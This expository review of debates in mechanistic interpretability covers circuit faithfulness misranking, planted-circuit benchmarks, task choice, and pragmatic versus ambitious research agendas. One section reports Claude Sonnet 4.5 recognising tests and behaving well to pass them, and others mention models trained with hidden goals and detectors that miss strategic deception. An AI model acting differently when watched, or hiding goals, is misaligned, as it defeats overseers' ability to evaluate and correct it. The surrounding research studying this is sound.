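### When the faithfulness score picks the worse circuit

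Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score. They used four published circuits (for IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms) and ten InterpBench models. For each task, they compared the faithfulness and behaviour of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, and behaviour by how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts (or, for greater-than, any valid later year). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the worse behaviour.

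They first made variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others. When they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of variants of the published circuits. For the greater-than circuit, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they set that activity to zero instead.

They then compared circuits that four search methods had found. The table gives the share of misranked pairs across all four methods.

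| What replaces the activity outside the circuit | Tasks with published circuits | InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activity | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Many of these errors are small. When the ablation used activity from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits for the published tasks behaved only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average, depending on the search method. Each test also had just 100 prompts. The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, since a tiny change in probability can switch the top answer. But the error rates for zero ablation are high enough that researchers shouldn't rely on it to choose between two good circuits.

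Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking partly to the ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. Similarly, the isolated IOI circuit did better than the full model when Nainani and colleagues repeated Mary's name. To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 clear cases of misranking and restored some of the original activity outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose what to restore and on new ones. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per case, and the result doesn't show how often the same procedure would make a correct ranking wrong.

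### Using planted and published circuits as answer keys

The same experiments show that some published circuits are less reliable than others as a standard for testing search methods. The IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99% of new prompts, but the docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34%. A search that recovered the docstring circuit exactly would get a perfect score, even though that circuit describes the model poorly.

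Planted circuits do much better here, agreeing with the model between 97% and 100% of the time. Yet in nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits found by averaged attribution patching agreed with the model slightly more often, on average, than the planted circuit did. Either a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the planted mechanism, or the model uses slightly more than the planted circuit. Geng and colleagues accept that agreement with the model doesn't establish that a circuit is the actual mechanism.

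The lower misranking rates in the InterpBench models fit the suspicion that planted circuits are cleaner than learned ones, although the tasks and candidate circuits also differ. Each InterpBench model performs one task, and its training discouraged components outside the planted circuit from contributing. GPT-2 small learned IOI along with many other text tasks, and other heads take over when researchers remove the Name Movers. A method can score very well on InterpBench without having to handle such backups.

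*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) moves towards a more realistic test by planting a behaviour in a pretrained language model. The method adds small trainable modules to the model. During further training, examples of the chosen behaviour can change only a reserved set of units in these modules, while all other examples can change every unit. A circuit for the behaviour should then lie inside the reserved set. The researchers check this by ablating the set on new prompts.

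This gives a less complete answer key than a compiled program, because it identifies where the circuit should be but not which of the reserved units form it. Because training confined the behaviour to those units, it may also be unusually easy to separate from the rest of the model. Ordinary pretraining doesn't limit where a model learns to complete an IOI sentence.

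## What researchers say about which tasks to study

Even with a method that finds planted circuits, researchers must choose a task worth studying. They disagree about which tasks qualify, mostly in position papers, talks and forum posts. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, once encouraged people to train tiny models on algorithmic tasks, but now leads a team at Google DeepMind that holds such projects to a higher standard than others.

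### Practice and puzzling behaviour

Nanda argued early on for small tasks partly because a beginner can practise on a model that does only one thing, and an experienced researcher can test a new method there before trusting it on a language model. People still use small tasks this way. Most months, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers readers a new small network to reverse-engineer. In one puzzle, the network reads ten symbols and predicts how many different ones there are.

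Nanda was keener on using a toy model to isolate behaviour that nobody understands. The main example was grokking, the modular addition model's long delay between memorising its training data and getting new examples right. Once Nanda and colleagues knew that their model added by rotation, they could look for that mechanism throughout training. The mechanism had been forming gradually while performance on new examples seemed stuck. The improvement looked sudden because the memorised answers interfered until training removed them.

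Nanda recommended studying other puzzles the same way, by finding the simplest setting that still shows the behaviour, explaining the model, and then checking the explanation in larger models or on other tasks. People often skip the check, and Nanda has criticised researchers who build elegant theories from toy models without ever testing them in the language models they care about.

Even an expert can guess wrong about whether a mechanism will carry over to other problems, so researchers need to test it. Nanda expected none of the Fourier mechanism to carry over, but Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles.

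### Starting from known algorithms

Eberle and colleagues want researchers to choose small tasks more systematically. They argue that findings such as copy suppression and function vectors remain isolated, with no theory of how models combine these mechanisms. They also think too many circuit studies begin without a clear hypothesis.

Their own study therefore started from known search procedures and looked for signs of them in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described which rooms connect to which, and the model had to judge whether a path was valid. Breadth-first search checks every room one step away before going further, while depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying the next. At each layer, the researchers treated the two rooms with the most similar representations as the model's current step. On average, only 18% of the steps matched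 a breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched a depth-first search.

The researchers conclude that the models don't follow either method closely. But they assume that each step takes one layer and makes two rooms look alike, so a model that searched in some other form would also fail their test.

Researchers who look only for known algorithms can also miss the one a model uses. Someone who searched Claude 3.5 Haiku only for the addition method taught in school would have missed how it adds, and Nanda did not expect a network to add by rotation. The library that Eberle and colleagues propose allows for this by including operations that researchers discover by observation. But small tasks then help less than they seem to, because researchers can know the right answer and still not think of the model's algorithm.

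### The complaint about IOI

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, an essay from around the end of 2024, says that IOI was still the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model. It argues that if the methods worked well, researchers would already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters. Its author had looked for a circuit behind refusals in a small Gemma model and found little.

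The author wanted to understand models' goals and beliefs, and cared about modular addition only if it helped with such questions. The author recommends learning from how models behave, without starting from a theory of their internals. For example, researchers had found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". A commenter objected that such work hardly looks inside models, so "interpretability" is a confusing name for it. The author agreed that "model internals" was a misnomer, and said that how inputs lead to outputs is what ultimately matters.

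The author also doubted that such work is useful practice. In six months of circuit research, the author learned to be sceptical and to experiment quickly, but learned little about training or evaluating language models. The author notes that this is one person's experience, and Google DeepMind's team reports that its members' skills transferred well to other safety problems.

The complaint about IOI is weaker now that Lindsey and colleagues have traced a range of computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) counts even that work among explanations that come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. It describes existing studies of agents, which choose a series of actions, as limited to toy environments or static settings. Researchers have found more circuits since 2024, but they still know little about the settings that worried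 the essay's author.

### Explanations that hold only on narrow inputs

Participants in a forum exchange discussed whether an explanation is worth having if it holds only for a narrow set of inputs. The exchange started from Elhage and colleagues' claim that a very small model, a one-layer transformer without MLP layers, can be understood by reading tables from its weights. Each table entry shows how an earlier token and the current token together change the score of a possible next token.

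A critic replied with a task that has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two together. Knowing only that a string contains A, or only that it contains C, leaves T and F equally likely, so adding up separate entries can't solve the task.

Two attention heads in one layer can solve the task, because a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. The first head attends to B if the string contains one, and then writes nothing. If the string starts with A, the head attends to C or D instead, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head handles strings that start with B, and writes F for C and T for D. The weights contain an entry linking C to T, but it has almost no effect when B is present. The critic concluded that researchers should expect to need the data as well as the weights to understand a model.

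An Anthropic researcher who worked on the original paper agreed that examples help, as watching a program run does, but mainly wanted to know whether models would be safe in situations unlike those already studied. The researcher therefore worried more about an explanation that works on narrow inputs and breaks elsewhere than about a general one with gaps.

The researcher had once studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions, and quickly found interesting patterns. On the full range of training text, the same components did other things, often most of the time. The researcher suspected superposition, in which a model represents more features in its activity than it has dimensions, so one component takes part in many computations. The researcher slightly preferred to study a toy model trained only on the narrow task, because an explanation of that model is more likely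 to be true of everything it does.

A participant from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. This participant had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of web text and thought that IOI was far from central to what GPT-2 small learns. The participant also doubted that the IOI circuit was much more interesting than one from a model trained only on IOI. But the participant defended narrow studies as a way to explain why a model behaves strangely in a narrow set of situations, even if the explanation has to mention what the model does elsewhere.

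The researcher described the arithmetic investigation as casual. Some of those components may also have been doing the same job in a form that was hard to recognize, like the features that add 36 and 59 in a journal citation. Copy suppression is firmer evidence for the worry about narrow tasks, because studying head L10H7 only on IOI sentences gave a misleading picture of it. But researchers first found that head by studying IOI, which is a good reason to follow a narrow study with a broad one rather than skip the narrow study.

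### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had given up on reverse-engineering networks in near-complete detail. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Newer models also showed behaviour that mattered more for safety, such as recognising when they are being tested, and researchers could now study it directly.

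The team calls its new approach pragmatic. A researcher picks a North Star, the essay's term for a practical aim that would help make future, highly capable AI safe. Since nobody can study those systems yet, the researcher also picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the aim.

Nanda's main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour at first, apparently because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The aim is to stop future models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour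 in a current model.

Proxy tasks and algorithmic tasks are different kinds of thing, although researchers may call both of them "tasks".

| | Algorithmic task | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to do it | The model | The researcher |
| What counts as success | Giving the answer that an exact rule determines | Passing a test that tracks a practical aim |
| Why researchers choose it | They know the right answer | Success would be evidence of progress towards the aim |
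| Example | Choosing "Mary" over "John" | Stopping a model from acting differently when tested |

Wang and colleagues predicted that mentioning the correct name a second time would make GPT-2 small fail at indirect object identification (IOI). The Google DeepMind team accepts falsifiable predictions like this as proxy tasks, but it also requires the behaviour being explained to bear on a practical aim, and it is hard to say what aim IOI serves. The team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of good places to explore because findings there may be quirks that don't generalise. It says great projects on such models are still possible if they have a convincing aim and proxy task.

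The team came to value proxy tasks through its work with sparse autoencoders. In 2024, it spent months improving scores for how well these tools reconstruct a model's activity, but learned little about what the tools were good for. It learned more from practical tests, which showed that the tools helped when researchers didn't know what to look for, but that simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a known concept. Similarly, a rise in faithfulness on IOI from 87% to 95% doesn't show what anyone can now do with the circuit.

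Nanda doesn't consider this applied interpretability, because the proxy task provides feedback and isn't the goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, preferably for a fixed period of about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they found.

### Objections to proxy tasks

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to their actual goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways this could happen. A critic replied in 2026 that this advice doesn't explain who should check, when, or how anyone would notice the problem.

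The objection is serious because proxy tasks depend on transfer just as algorithmic tasks do. A researcher who finds an attention head using IOI sentences can test it on web pages right away, but one who suppresses test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't yet test the method on the future models it is meant for. The proxy task is probably much closer to its aim than IOI is, but the remaining gap is harder to measure.

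Another objection from 2026 is that researchers may end up improving scores instead of understanding models. Methods that look inside models need more resources than methods that don't, and pragmatic researchers compare the two. The research that continues is then whatever raised the score, whether or not it helped anyone understand how the model works. The critic points to a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activity in words. Its developers acknowledge that it could describe structure that isn't in the activity, so a useful result might not be an explanation.

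A Google DeepMind essay argues that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The essay points out a loophole in this test. The investigators could do part of the work by searching text, because their data included some obviously suspicious training documents.

Understanding a mechanism can also be useful in ways that no score would detect. The essay lists self-repair among the main obstacles to interpreting models. In IOI, for example, backup heads take over when the Name Movers are ablated. Studying this did not make any model safer, but it helps researchers avoid misreading ablations in any model.

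Some readers of the essay objected to planning research around its likely use. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that safety methods are more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why the methods work. Gao also thinks the field has progressed since the IOI study. In models trained to use few connections, Gao's group explained behaviours roughly as complex as the one in that study with about six neurons and attention channels (a single head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels).

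The group also used a broader test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text, not just over sentences from one template. This partly addresses the worry about narrow inputs. But the group trained these models specially to be interpretable, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests.

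One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a model that contains so much detail about the world. Another, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might explain a model on each of many small sets of inputs and never find an explanation that covers them all. Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred both ways between fewer than half of the pairs of variants they tested, so researchers may not find one explanation that covers even a single task.

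The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks researchers who want to understand networks completely should start with much smaller ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. To test an explanation of a network, ARC uses it to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on any examples. A good explanation should give an estimate at least as precise as running examples would with the same amount of computation.

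This worked for a network with 10 parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. Its answer should switch exactly where the numbers are equal. From the weights, the researchers worked out that in the regions where mistakes occur, the network weighs the two numbers equally to within about one part in $2^{11}$. This gives

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

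which is very close to the measured rate. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters too, but not one with 432 that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far while leaving one number out. They even used this idea to design a more accurate network by hand, but they still can't estimate the trained network's accuracy well enough from its weights.

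ARC calls understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. The argument can't rest on a shared mechanism, because a language model may find the second-largest number in a completely different way. It is stronger as an argument about difficulty, since researchers who can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters are unlikely to fully explain one with billions. Hilton was still making the case for such small models in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026).

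### What divides them

The researchers disagree partly because they have different goals. Eberle and colleagues want a general account of how models solve problems, which they hope will also lead to better architectures. They consider a new algorithm a result in itself. Google DeepMind wants its work to help make advanced AI safe within about ten years, so it values an algorithm only if it helps achieve that goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) falls between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. It agrees with the pragmatists that research has to start from actual behaviour and data, but argues that each camp misses something important.

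Researchers also expect different things to transfer. Eberle and colleagues expect most basic operations to be useful across many tasks, which would make small tasks an efficient way to find them. Gao hopes that small models will reveal recurring patterns. Google DeepMind expects methods to transfer more than findings, because future models will differ from today's. ARC's programme needs only the methods to transfer.

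Evidence about how often models reuse operations across tasks could settle part of this dispute. If models reuse most operations, even a team with a purely practical aim could save time by studying them first in small tasks. If they reuse few, the library that Eberle and colleagues propose would need new entries for almost every task. That would hardly affect Google DeepMind's approach, but the company would still have to show that its methods work on future models.
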